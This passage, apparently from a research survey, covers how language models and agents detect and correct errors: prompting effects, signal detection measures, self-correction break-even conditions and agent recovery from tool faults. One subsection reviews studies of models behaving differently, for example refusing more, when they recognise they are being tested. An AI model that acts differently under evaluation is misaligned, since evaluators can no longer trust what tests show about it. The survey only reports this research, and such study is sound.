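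These scores combine very different kinds of error. GPT-4o scored 73.0 on factual errors but 6.5 on mistakes in spelling, grammar and punctuation. Users often want a misspelled question answered without comment, so the average understates how useful the models are. The main experiments did not include an instruction to check for errors, but they included tests of adding worked examples to the prompt. One example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 42.1 to 73.3, and three raised it to 82.0. The examples probably showed the model that questions might contain errors and that it should point them out.

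An instruction helps more when it names the kind of error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 full-length conference papers, such as changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place. When asked for an ordinary review, two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Pixtral Large, caught 12.1% of the errors. In a second prompt, Alharbi told them to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and to check descriptions of figures against the figures. Those were the main kinds of mismatch planted, yet detection rose only to 22.2%. Alharbi used the second prompt only on papers with planted errors, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

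*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured false alarms as well as detection. When asked only whether a piece of reasoning contained an error, a model reviewer caught 31% of planted omissions. A prompt based on a list of error types raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions raised it to 90%, but the reviewer also flagged 50% of sound reasoning, up from 20%, and caught fewer errors of other kinds. A user can write such a prompt only if they already suspect the type of error.

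In real use, a second message may help even if it doesn't ask for a check. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a model that read chemistry results with five planted flaws, such as a yield above 100%. It found three at first and the other two after a follow-up message. A later request to audit every line added nothing, because the model had already found them all. Five flaws are too few to generalize from, but the case shows why testers should not assume that an instruction caused everything a model finds after receiving it.

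### Models trained to check their reasoning

The models in the 2023 experiments came before the use of reinforcement learning to train long reasoning. In a later addition to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to recognise and fix mistakes as it works. Such a model may correct itself several times before it gives its first answer. Asking it to revise that answer then tests only whether it can fix the errors that remain, so a small gain is no longer good evidence that the model cannot correct itself.

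Reasoning models do recover from many planted slips that stop other models, as the experiments of Tsui and of Silver and colleagues showed. The PCBench results on unprompted detection are less encouraging. Li and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which gives a second matched comparison:

| Model | No instruction, reasoning off | No instruction, reasoning on | Instruction, reasoning off | Instruction, reasoning on |
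|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 20.6% | 26.8% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 24.8% | 32.4% | 61.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.7% | 35.3% | 70.0% | 70.1% |

Reasoning raised unprompted detection by 6 to 11 percentage points and made little difference once the prompt asked for a check. A simple instruction to check had a much larger effect than reasoning. Without the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 reported about half as many flaws as DeepSeek-V3, although the company trained R1 for reasoning from the same base model. OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest gap, reporting 4.0% of flaws without the instruction and 74.2% with it. Silent detection, as in the yarn problem, may explain part of these results.

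More recent models still overlook many errors when nobody asks about them. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family, on 400 matched pairs of requests for recommendations. One request in each pair rested on a false or contradictory premise, and the other was sound. The models caught 49.5% of the flawed requests and raised false alarms on 0.55% of the sound ones. The catch rate is higher than most unprompted rates on PCBench, but the tasks are too different to measure progress. The low false-alarm rate suggests that these models could report more suspected errors without troubling users much. Locating errors in long records also remains hard, as GPT-5.5's results on failed software runs showed.

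An instruction to check may help current coding agents less than it helped the models in PCBench. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested such an instruction with seven recent models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The change in task success ranged from −2.4 to +8.0 percentage points, with an average gain of 3.3. The agents may already have been checking their work, or the extra checks may have missed the errors that mattered, but success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

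*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another study of coding agents, has a design that could help separate error detection from repair. In one condition, the agent receives an outside message that its code failed verification and gets one chance to repair it. In another, a model has to judge the finished code without such a message, which tests whether it could have supplied the warning.

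### Whether models check more when they recognise a test

A model may also catch more errors in a test that doesn't mention them, if it recognises that it is being tested and works more carefully. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether this happens. Researchers have mainly studied how recognising a test affects safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than how thoroughly a model checks its work.

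Even for safety, the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which open reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a possible test. It also cites work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such mentions made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken signs of test awareness, and the effects differed between models. According to research cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), models respond more to signs of a safety test than to signs of an ability test. If that also holds for error checking, recognising an ordinary mathematics or coding test might have little effect, but this is an inference from research on other behaviour.

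Recognising a test could also make a model less likely to report an error. While working on the yarn problem, DeepSeek-R1 considered whether the extra number was there "to test if we can recognize which numbers to use". It then ignored the quarter skein as a distractor. That might be a sensible way to find the expected answer in a school exercise, but a customer who had typed the wrong amount of yarn into an order would need the model to mention the contradiction.

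## False alarms and the share of work that contains errors

An instruction to look for errors can raise a model's catch rate by making the model better at telling faulty work from sound work, or just by making it flag more of both. The benchmark in *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) has 2,526 bibliography entries, some correct and some with fabricated or wrong details. Several small open models flagged more than 95% of the entries they checked. Their catch rates were high, but their flags gave almost no information about which entries were false.

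### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, distinguishes a reviewer's skill at spotting errors from their readiness to report them. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some evidence of an error, and that the reviewer reports an error when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Faulty items give more evidence on average, but some correct items look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine.

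Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from faulty items and from correct ones, in units of their spread. The threshold, written c, is its position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A reviewer with a negative c reports errors readily, and one with a positive c holds back. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate:

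d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Two of the models Kim and colleagues tested had nearly the same catch rate but very different false alarm rates. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false entries and flagged 15.4% of the correct ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% and flagged 70.2%.

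| Model | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.32 | −1.02 | 2.34 | −0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.35 | 0.53 | 0.82 | −0.94 |

DeepSeek matched Claude's catch rate only because its threshold for flagging entries was much lower. If its threshold had been high enough to flag only 15.4% of the correct entries, as Claude's was, DeepSeek would have caught about 42% of the false ones, according to the formulas.

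These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among faulty and correct items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where the evidence varies more among faulty items, which seems likely when some errors are blatant and others subtle. In those cases, researchers need results at several thresholds, for example from confidence ratings, because a d′ calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates depends partly on the threshold.

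A model's threshold can also change between tests. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, rewording the prompt changed models' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, under the same model name.

### How many reports are right

Tests often contain about as many faulty items as correct ones, while ordinary work may contain far fewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors, raises false alarms on 10% of correct items, and checks 1,000 items:

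| Faulty items | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. If *p* is the error prevalence, then

odds that a report is right = *p* / (1 − *p*) × H / F

For this reviewer, H/F is 8. If 2% of items contain errors, the odds that a flagged item contains one are 8 to 49, so about 14% of the reviewer's reports are right. For half of them to be right, it could flag no more than about 1.6% of the correct items.

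By the same calculation, the citation checkers' flags would be right much less often if false entries were rare. About 54% of the entries in the main set were false, and 87% of Claude's flags were right. If 2% of entries were false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions, only about 11% of Claude's flags would be right. DeepSeek's share would fall from 61% to less than 3%. At the same 2% error rate, the hardware reviewers that rejected 24% of correct modules would be right in about 8% of their reports.

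Gemini 2.5 Pro would do best among the independent language models, with 16% of its flags right, although its d′ of 1.58 is well below Claude's. It flagged only 5% of the correct entries but missed more than half of the false ones.

Even 2% may be too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, or about 1%. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of references that were fabricated would be much smaller. The audit may have missed some fabrications, and HALLMARK also counts real papers cited with wrong details. But if one reference in 1,000 were false, only about one in 170 of Claude's flags would be right.

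The false-alarm rate can also be higher in current work than in a test. Most of the correct entries in the benchmark's main set describe papers from 2021 to 2023, which the models may have seen in training. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% on that set to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Models with older training data tended to treat any unfamiliar paper as fabricated.

### Warnings that users ignore

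Catching an error helps only if someone acts on the report. If users can't tell which reports are right and check only a fixed share of them, the effective catch rate is the model's catch rate multiplied by that share. In the 2% example, a user who checks a quarter of the 114 reports finds about four of the 20 errors, so the effective catch rate is 20% instead of 80%.

A stricter reviewer that caught 50% of errors and flagged 1% of correct items could do better. It would produce about 20 reports, and a user who read them all would find ten errors.

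There is evidence from other fields that people stop responding to alarms when many are false. According to a blog post by Vivian Voss, between 85% and 99% of alarms from clinical monitors are false or need no action, and nurses stop responding to them. In *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), a discussion between mb and pm215 on the Linux news site LWN, pm215 summarises an article by developers at Coverity, a company that makes software for finding bugs in code. Users tended to reject the tool if the first few reports were wrong. The developers considered more than 30% false reports "definitely bad" and aimed for less than 20%.

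If those percentages refer to the share of reports that are false, as is usual for such tools, they are hard to meet. If 2% of items contain errors, a reviewer that catches 80% of the errors would meet the 20% target only if it flagged no more than about 0.4% of correct items.

### Whether prevalence changes the threshold

A sensible reviewer should report fewer errors when errors are rare. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the threshold with the highest expected value. The reviewer should report an error only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from faulty work as from correct work, where

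β = (1 − *p*) / *p* × (value of accepting correct work + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

If the stakes are equal, so that the second fraction is 1, β is 1 when half of the items are faulty and 49 when 2% are. For a reviewer with Claude's d′ of 2.34, the best threshold gives an 88% catch rate and 12% false alarms at 50% prevalence, but a 31% catch rate and 0.2% false alarms at 2% prevalence. The same reviewer, with the same sensitivity, could therefore catch 88% of errors in a controlled test and 31% in real use while making the best decisions in both settings. These figures depend heavily on the assumed bell curves, and the threshold should stay lower if misses do much more harm than false alarms.

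People miss more targets when targets are rare. Voss describes an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe published in Nature in 2005, in which trained observers missed about 7% of common targets and 30% or more of rare ones. The effect persisted when the observers knew about it in advance.

The evidence for language models is indirect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and told them what share came from each. The stated share mainly changed the models' threshold for calling a text AI-written. Models that had only been through initial training on large amounts of text adjusted less than an ideal reviewer would, and most of the versions trained further as assistants adjusted more. This shows that a model can respond to prevalence when a prompt states it, though the task was not error detection.

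*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes experiments that told models how many language errors to expect in a passage. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one error when given no number and six when told to expect six. The five additions were trivial or not errors. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from reporting eleven errors to reporting two when told to expect two. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported two errors in a passage with three, although the prompt said five. The paper presents these results as case studies, so they show that a stated number can change what a model reports but don't measure how often it does.

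Users rarely know what share of the work contains errors, let alone tell the model. A model might infer it from earlier items in the same conversation, but not if each item arrives in a new conversation. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) cites a study by Sid-Ali Temkit in which the judgments of 12 models drifted slightly towards the tone of the preceding conversation. On that basis, a run of good work would make a model less likely to report an error in the next item, much as people are less likely to report a target when targets are rare. The paper's own experiment, published in August 2026, found a different effect.

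### Leniency after a review and repair

Mazaheri and Mazaheri had three open models review solutions to mathematics problems that human annotators had already marked as right or wrong. In some conversations, the model had already reviewed a solution to a different problem and answered a request to repair it. In a control condition, the earlier exchange was about as long but did not involve a review. The request to review the new solution was the same in every condition.

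The earlier review and repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control. The next table instead compares the earlier review and repair with no earlier exchange, for one prompt wording. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | False alarms | Errors caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
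| Qwen3.6 27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the change was statistically significant in 13. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them. But the test for sensitivity was only half as precise, and estimated sensitivity rose in 13 combinations, so a small improvement is possible.

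The solutions came from a benchmark, and the model had written only the review and the repair, so this finding is not quite about models that have corrected their own work. The two Qwen models had found no error in more than 85% of the earlier solutions, so they usually had nothing to repair. Labeling the earlier exchange as the same model's or another model's also made almost no difference for them. For Ministral, an exchange about a faulty solution lowered later false alarms by a further 4 to 6 points, the opposite of what one would expect from Temkit's result.

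The leniency was mostly useful in this test. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 wrong and eight defensible. In the table, Ministral's detection rate fell by 1.2 points and its false alarm rate fell by 6.5 points. Leniency would therefore reduce its total mistakes unless more than about 84% of the solutions were faulty, as they were in the set Tyen and colleagues used.

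The effect may not apply to every model. The researchers excluded two Gemma models whose false-alarm rates did not respond to instructions to be strict or lenient, and one of these raised slightly more false alarms after a review and repair. When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, their false-alarm rates were only about 6%. The earlier exchange still reduced false alarms by almost a fifth compared with the control, but it did not clearly improve overall accuracy.

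### When a round of self-correction helps

False alarms matter even more when a model acts on its own reports. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right before a round of self-correction, *f* the share of wrong answers that the round fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is

*A*′ = *A*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *A*)*f*

The change is (1 − *A*)*f* − *As*, which is positive only if

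*f* / *s* > *A* / (1 − *A*)

At 90% accuracy, 100 answers include 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. A round of correction that fixes 30% of the wrong answers adds three right ones. Accuracy rises only if the same round spoils fewer than three of the 90 answers that were already right, which is less than 3.3% of them.

The condition becomes stricter as a model's accuracy rises. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that *f* must be more than 3 times *s* at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times *s* at 95%. At 95%, a round that spoils more than about 5.3% of the right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

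Accuracy before and after a round of revision does not show how many errors the model caught. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one revision. Reitich shows that the model could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need a record of each answer before and after the revision.

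*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) connects the condition to detection. If a model changes only the answers it flags, *f* is the catch rate times the chance of repairing a flagged wrong answer, and *s* is the false-alarm rate times the chance of breaking a flagged right one. Combining this with the formula for the odds that a report is right gives another version of the condition:

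(odds that a report is right) × (chance of repair / chance of breaking) > 1

If a model is as likely to repair a wrong answer it flags as to break a right one, self-correction helps only when more than half of its error reports are right. When 2% of answers are wrong, the reviewer that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right answers falls far short of that. For self-correction to help, it would have to be more than six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one. In the chemistry study, the most advanced models lost a little accuracy on physical constants, where they had few errors left to fix. Li's experiments showed that a model can also fix an answer without recognising it as wrong, and this version of the condition doesn't count such fixes.

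### Liu and Meng's measurements

Liu and Meng derived the same break-even condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (April 2026) and tested it on seven models, using two sets of mathematics problems and one set of general reasoning questions. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. It lowered accuracy for the other four models, including GPT-5.

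The models that did not lose accuracy all changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. This limit is specific to the models and tasks in the study. A model with 90% accuracy that fixes 30% of its wrong answers can still gain accuracy while spoiling 3% of its right ones. If it fixed only 4.5% of its wrong answers, it would break even when it spoiled 0.5% of its right ones.

Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. The small gain suggests that the prompt mainly prevented harmful changes and did little to help the model fix errors. Liu and Meng think better fix rates probably require training. The original loss also shows that the damage built up over repeated rounds, because changing 2% of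 right answers to wrong ones can lower accuracy by at most two points in a single round.

Their model assumes that *f* and *s* stay the same in every round, and that an answer's chance of changing depends only on whether it is currently right. Repeated rounds then move accuracy towards

*f* / (*f* + *s*)

With a fix rate of 30% and a spoil rate of 5%, this limit is about 86%, so a model that starts at 90% accuracy gets worse with each round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had earlier derived a formula of the same form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. In their formula, the distance to the limit shrinks by a constant factor each round.

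The rates probably don't stay constant. The errors left after one round tend to be the harder ones, so *f* should fall. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models also became worse over successive rounds at recognising the right answers still under revision. Selection could explain this too, because if a model stops revising the answers it accepts, the right answers that remain are those it has already doubted. Self-correction in that study still fixed more answers than it spoiled.

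The rates also depend on the mix of problems. Reitich measured how often Mistral fixed or spoiled its arithmetic answers after reading Llama 3.2's solutions. When new problems had the same mix of complexity as the original ones, a single pair of rates predicted Mistral's final accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on average. When the new problems all had the same level of complexity, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points, or 3.8 with separate rates for each level. Fix and spoil rates from a benchmark can therefore mispredict accuracy in ordinary work, even when the model and instructions are the same.

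## Errors and warning signals during agent work

A model that rereads its own answer has little to check it against except the question. An agent gets a response after every action, which can reveal an error that rereading would have missed. How often agents catch errors therefore depends partly on what their tools and screens show them, and this can differ greatly between a test and ordinary work.

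### How an agent learns of an error

The clearest signal is an error message. If an agent calls a tool with an unknown parameter, the tool rejects the call, and the agent only has to read the reply. A failed software test also shows that something is wrong, but the agent still has to find the cause.

Sometimes the only sign of an error is an unexpected page. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, while searching for a flight, selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed "SEA" there, recognised the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

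Many errors produce no warning signal. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that turns on data roaming for the wrong phone line. The system reports success because it did what the agent asked. By contrast, the faults that researchers plant in recovery tests usually cause a failed call or a missing confirmation. A test built from such faults may give agents warnings they would not get about their own mistakes.

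Tools can fail silently too. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites an incident in which an agent received a stored error page instead of real content and wrote a confident, made-up analysis of it. In that system, 70% of the silent failures went unnoticed until a person read the output.

### Loud and quiet tool faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much an error message matters. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated systems, including a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. They formed three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary model. A program between the agent and its tools introduced one of four faults partway through a run:

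- The tool timed out.
- The tool was no longer available.
- The tool rejected a parameter, as if someone had renamed it.
- The tool returned a result in the normal format with a wrong value, such as a number moved by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

The first three faults came with an explicit error message. There were 1,920 trials, a fifth of them without a fault. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Kraishan then gave a judge model one tool result and the agent's next message, without revealing whether there had been a fault, and had it classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

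| Condition | Treated the result as a problem | Ended in the same state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The three faults with an error message averaged 91.3%, 32.5 points higher than wrong values. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and wrong values, because both typically occurred at the second step.

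The 26.8% serves as a false-alarm rate. It covers only fault-free trials in which the examined call succeeded, because the simulated systems also produce real errors, such as login problems. At that rate, d′ is about 2.0 for faults with a message and 0.8 for wrong values, so the agents could tell wrong values from normal ones, but much less reliably than they could detect faults with a message.

These rates depend on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as missing it. This may affect the comparison between reasoning and ordinary models. Reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They may have noticed fewer problems or reacted without commenting. The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with Kraishan on 86% of 92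 trials.

### Recovery against a clean run

Kraishan scored recovery by comparing the simulated system's final state in a run with a fault to the state the same model reached on the same task without one. A model that can't do a task even with working tools therefore doesn't count as failing to recover. But matching the fault-free run doesn't mean the model did the task correctly, because both runs could contain the same mistake.

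The models chose their words and actions partly at random, so two clean runs, meaning runs without a fault, often ended differently. Clean runs matched each other in 63.3% of cases overall, ranging from 41.7% for three of the models to 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs matched a clean run, only 2.9 points lower. Without the second set of clean runs for comparison, the wrong value would seem to have spoiled about 40% of the trials. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

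The small effect of wrong values may hide errors that reached the user. The program changed what the agent saw but not the data in the system. An agent could therefore give the user a wrong account balance and leave the system in the right state, and the run would still count as a recovery by this measure.

In 480 of the trials, the prompt also told the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This instruction did not improve detection of wrong values, which was 60.6% without it and 59.6% with it. A similar instruction had greatly improved detection on the flawed mathematics problems in PCBench. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check may be less effective when an agent is also carrying out a plan. The test covered one wording of the instruction and two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard prompt mentioned that a tool might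 behave unexpectedly, so agents in both conditions had some warning.

### Whether the agents could have known

Every fault in this experiment came from a tool, so the agent may still have had a correct plan that conflicted with the wrong value. An agent's own mistake may cause no such conflict. For example, an agent that books a flight for the wrong day will get a valid confirmation for that day. The 58.8% could therefore be too high for an agent's own silent errors.

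It could also understate the agents' ability, because some of the wrong values were probably impossible to recognise. An agent can notice that a fuel level exceeds the size of the tank, or that a list has lost an item since the previous step. But if it looks up a share price for the first time and gets a number 20% too high, it may have no reason to doubt it.

Suppose that a share *u* of the wrong values were unrecognisable, and that agents reported a problem with those as often as they did with correct results. The detection rate *D* for the recognisable values would then satisfy

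58.8% = *u* × 26.8% + (1 − *u*) × *D*

If 30% of the values were unrecognisable, *D* would be about 73%. If half were, it would be about 91%, the same as for faults with an error message. The experiment is good evidence that agents miss many silent faults, but it can't show how often they ignored visible evidence. A person could find out by sorting the wrong values into recognisable and unrecognisable ones. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes a related check on tool results with missing information. A human annotator judged that the right answer was still at least partly recoverable from all of the lightly altered results, 70% of the moderately altered ones and 35% of the heavily altered ones.

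### When a warning is not enough

*When Tools Fail* (2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with explicit tool faults and silent ones, such as a negative stock count. Some faults are temporary and others are permanent. Panthi and Abdelfattah used 80 of its harder tasks, all with silent faults, to test a program that checks tool results against simple rules, such as that a price must be positive. When a result broke a rule, the program added a warning and a list of tools the agent could use instead. Four models completed 10.9% of the tasks without the program and 28.1% with it.

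The list of tools seems to have produced most of that gain. In a separate test, warnings without the list brought no measurable improvement, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. These agents apparently needed to know both that something was wrong and what to do next.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also planted faults modelled on incidents in a real system. The program flagged about 46% of them. It caught 25 of 30 rule-breaking values, such as impossible numbers, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text. The warnings did not raise completion, since the agents already finished about two thirds of these tasks. Wrong values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them. About two thirds of these affected runs still passed, so counting completed tasks would have missed most of this damage.

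### Natural errors in recorded runs

Duan and colleagues' dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors that occurred naturally, rather than being planted, in 1,259 recorded agent runs on benchmark tasks. An error counted as recovered if the record later showed that the agent had removed it or got around it. Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in desktop tasks, which involved browsers, documents and spreadsheets, and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks.

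The gap between desktop and web tasks has several possible causes. GPT-5 performed all of the web tasks, while three other models performed the desktop tasks, and the agent software differed between the two. The web records also lacked screenshots, which made some recoveries harder to confirm.

Agents usually recovered quickly, with a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though one recovery took 78 steps. When an agent visibly recognised the error, it typically did so within about one step. The time from recognition to repair varied more. In desktop tasks, 73% of these recoveries came within two steps of recognition.

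Agents sometimes recovered from an error without showing that they had recognized it. In 553 of the 725 recoveries, the agent acknowledged the error or took an action clearly aimed at it. In the other 172 (24%), it did neither. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product and move on, with no sign in the record that it had noticed the loop.

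These figures count recognition only among the errors that agents recovered from, so they do not give a detection rate. The share of all errors that agents visibly recognised could be anywhere from 39%, if they recognised none of the other 678, to 88%, if they recognised all of those but failed to fix them.

### Differences between models

The desktop runs show why the recovery rate alone is a poor guide to how many errors remain. The last column divides each model's unrecovered errors by its number of runs.

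| Model | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Unrecovered errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |

Kimi recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired because it made fewer overall. On tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi. Sonnet 4.5's advantage therefore doesn't come from a difference in tasks.

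These counts depend on what annotators could see. Two models marked errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation, though they could see the models' labels. If an agent misread a number and produced a plausible spreadsheet, the record might contain no obvious sign of the error. The agent probably didn't correct most such errors either, so leaving them out would make the recovery rate too high. Errors that a model corrected in its private reasoning before acting may also be missing, which would make the rate too low.

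### Recovery and finished tasks

In ReInBench, 727 runs contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Duan and colleagues conclude that recovery can help agents complete tasks, which is surely true in some cases, since an agent cannot finish a form while typing in the wrong field.

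But the difference between 60.0% and 20.6% doesn't measure the effect of recovery, because easier tasks and stronger models make both recovery and completion more likely. The number of errors also matters. A run with one error can only have full recovery or none, so every run with partial recovery has at least two. This may be why runs with partial recovery completed the task slightly less often than runs with no recovery.

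The same caution applies to a finding about repeated errors. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. However, every comparison began with a successful recovery, and some types of error are easier to fix than others. An agent that fixes an error of an easy type will probably fix the next one of that type too. A better test would compare recovery rates for similar later errors after a successful first recovery and after a failed one.

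### Taking over a run that has gone wrong

Comparing models on natural errors is difficult because each model makes different ones. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) solved this by giving different agents the same errors. They collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on desktop tasks, and experts found the action that caused each failure. In one case, an agent had to save a report on the desktop, but its command put the file in the user's home folder.

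The experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers then replayed each run up to a chosen number of steps after the error and handed it to another agent, which received the recorded history as if it were its own. This produced 1,216 test cases. A judge model used the agent's first thought after taking over to classify whether the agent had recognised the error, and it agreed with people in at least 96% of a sample. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the whole task.

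| Agent | Recognised the error | Success, one step after the error | Success, five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% |

The first two agents recognised about the same share of errors, but the second succeeded more than twice as often. The second agent combines GPT 5.1, which plans the work, with a smaller model that finds the right place to click. Bu and colleagues think this division of work helped it act on what it had noticed. It also succeeded more often than it recognised the error at takeover, so in some cases it must have noticed the error later or got past it without mentioning it.

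The later the agents took over, the less often they succeeded. By then the computer was further from the right state, and the history contained more steps based on the mistake. It is less clear how much the error itself lowered success, because the paper describes the earliest takeover point both as the state just after the wrong action and as a correct history without it. Qwen3-VL-Plus succeeded in 55.1% of cases from that point and 46.1% one step after the error. This drop would show the effect of making the error only if the earliest history didn't already include it.

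Success depended heavily on the kind of error. Averaged over five agents, the success rate was 45.4% after a typing error and 43.1% after a click on the wrong button. It was 16.7% when the original agent had misunderstood the task, and 12.7% when it had worked on the wrong file, column or other target. This fits the earlier distinction between slips and misconceptions, though the tasks in each group may also have differed in difficulty.

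The researchers trained a model, RoTS-32B, partly on examples of recovery. The training helped, but a smaller version of the model did worse with too many such examples than with none. Even the trained model sometimes detected errors where there were none. When a shopping page failed to load fully, it classified the page as the wrong one and went back twice, although it could have continued from there.

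### An agent's own errors

Most agents in these tests inherited other agents' errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), six agents instead resumed their own failed runs, on tasks that often took more than 60 steps. Without a hint, the agents noticed an error in 19.8% to 37.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered most often, completing the task in 23.7% of cases, followed by GPT 5.5 at 21.7%.

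The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When they resumed 25 steps after the error, the original evidence was gone and none of them recovered. The result for the strongest models rests on few cases, since GPT 5.5 had only 27 failed runs. Resuming later also leaves more damage to repair, so lost screenshots may not be the only cause.

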